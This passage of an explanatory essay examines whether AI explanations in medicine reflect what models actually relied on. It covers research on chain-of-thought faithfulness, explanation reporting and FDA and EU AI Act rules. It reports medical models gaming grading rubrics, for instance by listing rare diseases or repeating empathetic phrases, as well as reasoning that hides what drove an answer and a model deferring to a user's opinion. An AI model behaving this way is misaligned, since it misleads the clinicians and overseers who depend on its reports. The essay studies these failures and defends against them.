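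Medical training alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues found that models with medical training mostly behaved like the others when the question changed, giving the same answer without mentioning the change. They didn't test the same model before and after clinicians graded its reasoning, so their results can't show whether that grading makes the problem worse.

There is stronger evidence that medical models exploit the standards developers use to grade them. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a consultation model against a rubric raised its coverage of the required content by 5 points but lowered the appropriateness of its answers by 28. Two other language models, which were not shown the rubric, then compared its answers with the untrained model's. One chose the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and the other in nearly all. *Reward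 Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same general pattern, with smaller effects, on HealthBench, a set of medical questions with its own rubrics.

Models can raise their scores in crude ways. The diagnostic models in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) added rare diseases to every case, or gave diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. Early in its training, *Doctor-R1* (2025) repeated empathetic statements to raise its empathy score. Its developers responded by giving medical accuracy more weight and adding manual reviews and penalties that could override other scores. Such measures can improve the answers, but a reviewer who reads only the reasoning still can't tell whether it omits something the model relied on, such as the ruler.

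### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the model

Training is safer when its target can be checked against the model's behaviour. An earlieratttempt, *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Tanneru and colleagues, tried several strategies for making reasoning more faithful, with only partial success. It measured faithfulness by giving the model more and more of the steps, much as Lanham and colleagues did. This test would not detect a ruler that the reasoning doesn't mention.

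Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, instead reward reasoning that lets a reader predict what the model would do if the question were different. The reader is another language model, called the simulator. In the version that uses hints, the training works as follows:

1. Software adds a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and keeps a copy without it.
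2. The model answers both versions, writing its reasoning each time.
3. The simulator reads the question with the hint, the model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts the model's answer to the version without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful.
4. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the reasoning to state the hint's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a text from which the simulator predicts correctly.
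5. Training makes the faithful texts more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely, and the process repeats for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the logarithm stable, the loss for one question x is

L = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − 0.4 · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x))

Here r⁺ and r⁻ are the faithful and unfaithful reasoning, y⁺ and y⁻ are the answers that follow them, and p is the probability the model assigns to each text. The weight R is highest where the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction, compared with a simulator that saw only the answer.

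A model can't earn this reward simply by mentioning every hint. If it wrongly attributes an answer to a hint, the simulator will usually predict the wrong answer for the other version. The main score accounts for this by multiplying the share of hint-driven answers that the simulator correctly identifies as hint-driven by the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not hint-driven, then taking the square root. For example, rates of 50% and 98% give √(0.50 × 0.98) = 0.70, or 70 points.

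Training raised this score for gpt-oss-120b by 31 to 48 points across four sets of questions. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator caught 12% of hint-driven answers before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning. When a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, was trained only on general exam questions, its score on medical board questions also rose, from 25 to 72 points.

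Instructions alone helped much less than training. The best prompt, which described the test to a large Qwen model, raised its score by 11 points, while training raised it by 36. Rewriting unfaithful reasoning also worked better than only rewarding the model's own successful attempts. It reached 78 points in two hours, while reward alone took over ten hours, and it did better on kinds of hints the model had not seen in training.

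In one example, training made the model's explanation faithful but didn't stop the model from deferring to the user. A woman asked whether it was wrong to have eaten her husband's last doughnut, and added that she thought it wasn't. Before training, the model answered "no" without mentioning her opinion. After training, it wrote that such behaviour is typically considered unacceptable, but that it would adjust its answer to her view, and again answered "no". A clinic would want to correct this deference too, and could now at least see it in the explanation.

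The results were much weaker when the change to the question wasn't an added hint in favour of an answer:

| Change to the question | Result of training |
|---|---|
| Hint in favour of an answer | Score rose from 34 to 72 |
| Hint against an answer | Score rose from 53 to 57 |
| General changes, such as asking about "least" instead of "most" | Simulator about 2 percentage points more accurate |

The first two rows are for the large Qwen model and the last is for gpt-oss-120b. On two of the four sets of questions, even the 2-point gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable rather than from better reasoning. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between training on hints and training on general changes.

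A further experiment suggests why. When the hint appeared only in the second version of the question, the model had to explain in advance how a hint would affect it and could only guess which kind to write about. So this training suits influences that developers can name beforehand. A hospital might use it for wrong diagnoses copied from official notes, which strongly misled GPT-5.4 in the audit by Linzmayer and Elhadad. There is no evidence yet that it would make a model mention a ruler in a photograph.

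The training has two known drawbacks. It usually lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points, though Hase and Potts think developers could avoid this by also rewarding correct answers. Setting R too high can also make the model easier to sway, because the largest rewards are for cases in which a hint changed the answer. Engineers should therefore measure how often hints change the model's answers, as well as how often the model mentions them. They should also test the model with kinds of hints left out of training.

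### Training a model to describe its own computation

Another approach uses the results of experiments on the model as training data. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) removed a hint from a question, or replaced some of the model's activations, and recorded the effect on its answer. They then trained a copy of the model to predict this effect in words, for example that the answer would change to B without the hint.

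They also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the same results. This tests whether a model has an advantage in describing itself. The table shows how often each model's description of Qwen3-8B matched the experiment exactly:

| Model writing the description | Removing a hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
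| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |

The training clearly worked, and Qwen described itself better than Llama described it. But Llama's 58.1% shows that a model can learn much of this from patterns in another model's behaviour. Qwen's 25-point lead is better evidence that it could use something about its own workings, although the two models also differ in other ways.

This is still a post hoc explanation, because the original model stays fixed and a separately trained copy describes it. The hint experiment covered only the model's immediate choice of an answer, not a long chain of reasoning, and about one description in six was wrong.

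To test a single hint, an engineer would do better to remove it and rerun the model, which gives the true result. Trained descriptions are more useful when there are too many possible influences to test, because they can suggest which experiments to run first. Li and colleagues warn that in high-stakes uses people must always validate such descriptions with more rigorous methods. They also worry that better descriptions could lead people to trust a model too much.

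### Showing something other than an explanation

If none of this works, or the model can't be retrained, the hospital can stop showing the explanation. The doctor still needs help deciding whether to follow the model's advice, but that help doesn't have to include a claim about how the model reached its advice.

One option is to cite a source. If the model recommends a drug, the screen can link to the guideline passage that covers it, and the doctor can check whether the passage applies to the patient. Labeling the link "relevant guideline" avoids the claim about the model that "recommended because of this guideline" would make. But a doctor may still assume that the model relied on the passage, and a real citation can make wrong advice more convincing, as true details did in the chest X-ray trial. A hospital should therefore test citations on readers before assuming that they are safer than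 explanations.

Showing similar past cases carries the same risk if the system selects them to support its answer. In the dermatology trial, lay readers who saw similar images with the predicted diagnosis lost more accuracy after wrong advice than those who saw only the AI's confidence. A fairer display would show the most similar confirmed cases, whatever their diagnosis. If these were three melanomas and five harmless moles, the dermatologist would see that lesions like this one are hard to classify.

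The most direct evidence supports showing people how the system performed on similar cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled study in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Their decisions improved when they were told how the AI had performed on earlier cases like the current one, but not when they were told its overall accuracy. The information about similar cases helped most when the AI was confident and wrong, which is when a doctor most needs a warning. It helped even though participants didn't report understanding the system any better. The abstract doesn't describe the participants as clinicians, so a hospital should repeat the comparison with its own doctors.

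For the clinic's classifier, such a record might read "right in 140 of 200 similar cases". The engineers have to decide what counts as similar. Suppose the classifier is right 90% of the time overall but only 70% of the time when the photograph includes a ruler. If the engineers match cases by the patient's age and the size of the mole, they mix photographs with and without rulers, and the record may show a figure close to 90%. If they match on rulers, the dermatologist sees the lower figure, but the engineers must first suspect that rulers matter. Matching photographs by the classifier's internal features might group those with rulers together without anyone having identified rulers as the problem, though the engineers would have to check that it does.

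The record also needs enough cases. With 14 right out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, a range that narrows to about 63% to 76% with 140 right out of 200. The clinic also has to know the correct diagnosis for each case. Dermatologists rarely biopsy a mole that looks harmless and gets a low score, so unless the clinic follows up with those patients, the record may lack melanomas that the classifier missed.

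The patient whose insurer refused to pay for a biopsy could not learn from any of these substitutes whether the postcode changed the decision. To show that, the insurer would have to run the program again with a different postcode and disclose the result.

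## Stating what an explanation can be relied on for

If the clinic keeps showing an explanation, it has to tell readers how far they can rely on it. "The system explains its diagnoses" could mean that the stated reasons support the diagnosis or that they produced it. These claims need different evidence, and developers often have evidence that the reasons support the diagnosis but write as if they had evidence that the reasons produced it.

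### How claims get inflated

The survey by Barez and colleagues measured how much researchers rest on chain of thought as an account of the model. It covered the 1,000 most recent preprints, dated 30 April 2024 to 5 June 2025, that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, sorted them into five levels. The example sentences below are invented:

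| Level | Role of chain of thought as an explanation | How a paper on the clinic's language model might put it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | "Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy." | 63.1% for L0 and L1 together |
| L1 | Rhetoric only | "We present a transparent model for skin lesions." | |
| L2 | Shown to people as an explanation, but nothing else depends on it | "The screen shows dermatologists the reasoning." | 15.2% |
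| L3 | The method depends on it | "We read the reasoning to find out why the model made mistakes." | 18.6% |
| L4 | A safety or deployment argument depends on it | "The model is safe for clinics because doctors can see its reasoning." | 3.1% |

A supplier can move from the L2 sentence to the L4 sentence without running any new experiments. The instructions to GPT-4o included a useful check for this, which is to ask which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought don't reflect the model's computation. At L1 none would, but at L4 the safety argument would fail. A buyer can apply the same check to a supplier's brochure.

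L3 and L4 together make up 21.7% of the papers, and this share did not decline over the period. They account for 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots, and 3 of 13 papers on law and finance.

The 21.7% is probably too high. GPT-4o read excerpts of up to 12,000 characters, not whole papers. Barez and colleagues classified 100 of the papers by hand without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two sets of labels were within one level of each other 80% of the time. That measure counts L2 and L3 as agreeing, although the headline figure depends on the boundary between them. GPT-4o also put ten papers in L3 or L4 that the human annotator had placed lower, nine of them in L0. Most of these disagreements involved papers that used chains of thought inside a method, for instance as a reward signal, without presenting them as explanations.

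If GPT-4o put about 22 of those 100 papers in the top two levels, as it did in the full set, it overcounted nearly half of them. The true share would then be closer to 12%, plus any papers it missed, a number Barez and colleagues don't report. The medical figure has the same weakness, since their extra checks on medical papers seem to concern the field and not the level. With only 35 papers, sampling error alone would allow a range of about 26% to 56%. Even at 12%, many methods and safety arguments would rely on something their developers may not have tested.

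### What to report

Barez and colleagues want researchers to publish tests of faithfulness next to any claim that a chain of thought explains a model, but they leave open which tests and what standard to meet. A workable procedure for any kind of explanation has five steps:

1. Name the claim. Either the explanation justifies the answer, or it reports the model's reasons. If the supplier makes both claims, list them separately.
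2. Name the test for each claim. Experts can check a justification against the case. A claim about the model's reasons needs an experiment on the model.
3. Give the result with the number of cases and the uncertainty.
4. Identify the exact versions of the model and the explanation method, the intended readers and the task.
5. List the cases where the explanation fails, and those that nobody has tested.

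If a language model judged the explanations, the third step should include its chance-corrected agreement with people, since a judge that nearly always answers "no" can still match most human labels. Jiang and colleagues' review of rubrics cites an audit of 21 judge models in which uncorrected agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than corrected agreement.

Lago and colleagues provide a reporting card for medical imaging that covers most of these steps. The first part describes the method, its software version, its audience and task, its known failures and how the developers validated it. The second part gives separate scores for consistency, plausibility, fidelity (faithfulness) and usefulness to clinicians.

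An explanation is consistent if small, irrelevant changes to the image leave it much the same, though it can still be wrong. When Lago and colleagues lowered the X-ray dose or rotated synthetic mammograms, the heat maps changed noticeably even though the model's accuracy stayed stable. If the clinic's explanation switched from "irregular border" to "uneven colour" whenever a nurse turned the camera, a dermatologist couldn't rely on it.

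The card is better than the procedure that comes with it. Lago and colleagues recommend testing the properties in order, with plausibility before fidelity, and rejecting any method that fails a test, so that experts don't waste time on poor explanations. A heat map that correctly showed the classifier relying on the clinic's ruler would then be rejected for not matching the lesion, and nobody would test its fidelity. They also advise evaluating the two properties independently, and the clinic should follow that advice instead. They set no pass marks, so developers have to choose and justify their own for each use.

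### Rubrics that grade the text

In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) use "expressed" reasoning to mean the use of information, the justification and the proposed decisions that a reader can observe in a response. Their rubric scores seven domains from 1 to 5: factual accuracy, quality of the reasoning process, diagnostic reasoning, reasoning about time, uncertainty, safety and communication. They state that a score is a judgement about the response and not direct evidence of the model's internal process, though a high score is easy to mistake for such evidence.

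The title of the second domain could still mislead a buyer. The domain covers whether each step follows from the evidence and whether the account is coherent, contains padding or omits anything a clinician would need. Suppose the clinic's language model relied on the ruler. If it writes "the border is irregular, which raises suspicion of melanoma", and the border is irregular, it can score well. If it writes "there is a ruler, so this is probably melanoma", it would presumably score lower, because the conclusion doesn't follow from clinical evidence. The lower score would be medically justified, even though the second explanation is more faithful to the model.

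Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested whether different raters using the rubric give the same scores, or whether the scores measure what they should. Their earlier review found that existing clinical instruments covered faithfulness less than any other property. It found only one clinical study, the audit by Afolabi and colleagues, that tested whether reasoning steps caused the answer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a checklist can verify what a text states but not why the model stated it, and they recommend a separate experiment alongside the rubric. A supplier who presents a rubric score should therefore list it under the claim that the explanation justifies the answer.

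### A statement for the ruler example

Suppose the clinic's original classifier has a generator that writes "irregular border" under each high score. The engineers take 200 such photographs, 120 with a ruler and 80 without. All the numbers here are invented, and the ranges are 95% intervals:

| | Claim about the mole | Claim about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **What the text claims** | The border is irregular. | The irregular border was a main reason for the score. |
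| **Test** | Three dermatologists judge the border without seeing the score or the text. | Engineers smooth the border and measure how far the score falls. They compare this with painting out the ruler or, if there is none, altering an equal area of nearby skin. |
| **Result** | Irregular in 176 of 200 photographs: 88% (83% to 92%) | With a ruler, the border mattered more in 18 of 120: 15% (10% to 22%). Without one, it mattered more than the nearby skin in 62 of 80: 78% (67% to 85%). |
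| **Known failures** | Moles with faint edges | Photographs with a ruler |
| **Not tested** | Photographs from other clinics | Photographs with hair across the mole |
| **Versions** | Generator 2.0 | Classifier 4.1 with generator 2.0 |
| **Can be relied on for** | Directing the dermatologist to a feature she can check | Nothing when a ruler is present. Otherwise, a rough indication that the border affected the score |

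A salesperson could truthfully advertise "88% accurate explanations", and most readers would take that as a claim about the classifier. Combining the two results on the classifier would be no better, because the combined figure, 80 of 200 (40%), depends mostly on how many photographs contain a ruler.

Few dermatologists will read the table during a consultation, so the screen should show a shorter version: "The border appears irregular. This text does not report how the program reached its score, which may depend on a ruler in the photograph." The clinic should check that dermatologists notice and understand this statement. It applies only until engineers retrain the classifier, because version 4.2 may rely on different features.

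### US guidance on decision support

In the United States, the most relevant wording concerns which software escapes regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, interprets four conditions in a federal statute. The guidance is not binding, but the conditions are. Exempt software

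- does not analyse medical images or signals
- works with medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines
- supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations
- enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so not rely primarily on the software.

The clinic's classifier fails the first condition because it analyses photographs of skin, so no explanation would exempt it. FDA's examples of regulated devices include software that analyses an image of a lesion to determine whether it is malignant. The condition about independent review matters for software such as a language model that reads a dermatologist's written findings and lists treatment options.

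For that condition, the FDA recommends identifying the inputs and describing the method, the data and the validation results in plain language. The output should also include relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the condition, partly because the doctor can't find out the "key variables that influenced the recommendations".

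Whether an unfaithful explanation could satisfy this condition depends on which of two meanings "basis" has. Suppose a language model recommends a drug because a colleague's note names it, but displays a guideline passage that supports the drug as its reason. The doctor can check whether the passage applies to the patient and reach her own decision. If "basis" means the medical grounds for the recommendation, the software arguably meets the condition, even though its stated reason did not affect its output.

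The mammogram example supports a stricter reading, because the colleague's note was a key variable and the software should therefore disclose it. The FDA also wants doctors to understand how the software's logic applied to each patient. But its recommendations don't include a test of which variables influenced the output, so a supplier could list the wrong ones in good faith.

FDA officials answered a question about language models at a March town hall, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). They said such software may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables independent review, but they had no specific recommendations on which usability tests would demonstrate this. A usability test could show that doctors understand the guideline passage, but not that the model used it.

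### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act are relevant to explanations. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, lets a person affected by a decision demand an explanation if an organisation based the decision on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

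Article 86 applies only to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A melanoma classifier that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device comes under a different annex, so its patients probably have no right to an explanation under this article. It is less clear whether the article covers the insurer's program that denied payment for a biopsy. Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but denying a single claim may not count as either.

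An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Provision | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Article 13, for systems in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86 | Probably still 2 August 2026 |

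The law firm Cuatrecasas gives the first two dates in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices among the regulated products. The third date is an inference from SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, which describes the postponed requirements as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX, so it may already apply. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part, so an insurer could argue that the right has no effect until December 2027. Anyone with a live case needs a lawyer's advice.

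Neither article mentions a test of faithfulness, so this is again interpretation. Under Article 13, a developer might argue that "irregular border" helps a hospital interpret a high score because it puts the score in terms dermatologists know. But the second half of the requirement seems to call for telling the hospital about the ruler too, since the hospital can't use the score appropriately without knowing about it.

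Under Article 86, the insurer could write that a program assisted its assessor and that the main element of the decision was the lack of "features suggestive of melanoma". The letter would be clear, and a patient might find it meaningful. But if the program would have approved the claim with a different postcode, the postcode was surely a main element, and leaving it out breaches the article's wording on any sensible reading. The European consumer organisation BEUC similarly argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The patient with the insurer's letter would be challenging the wrong reason and could not tell this from the letter.
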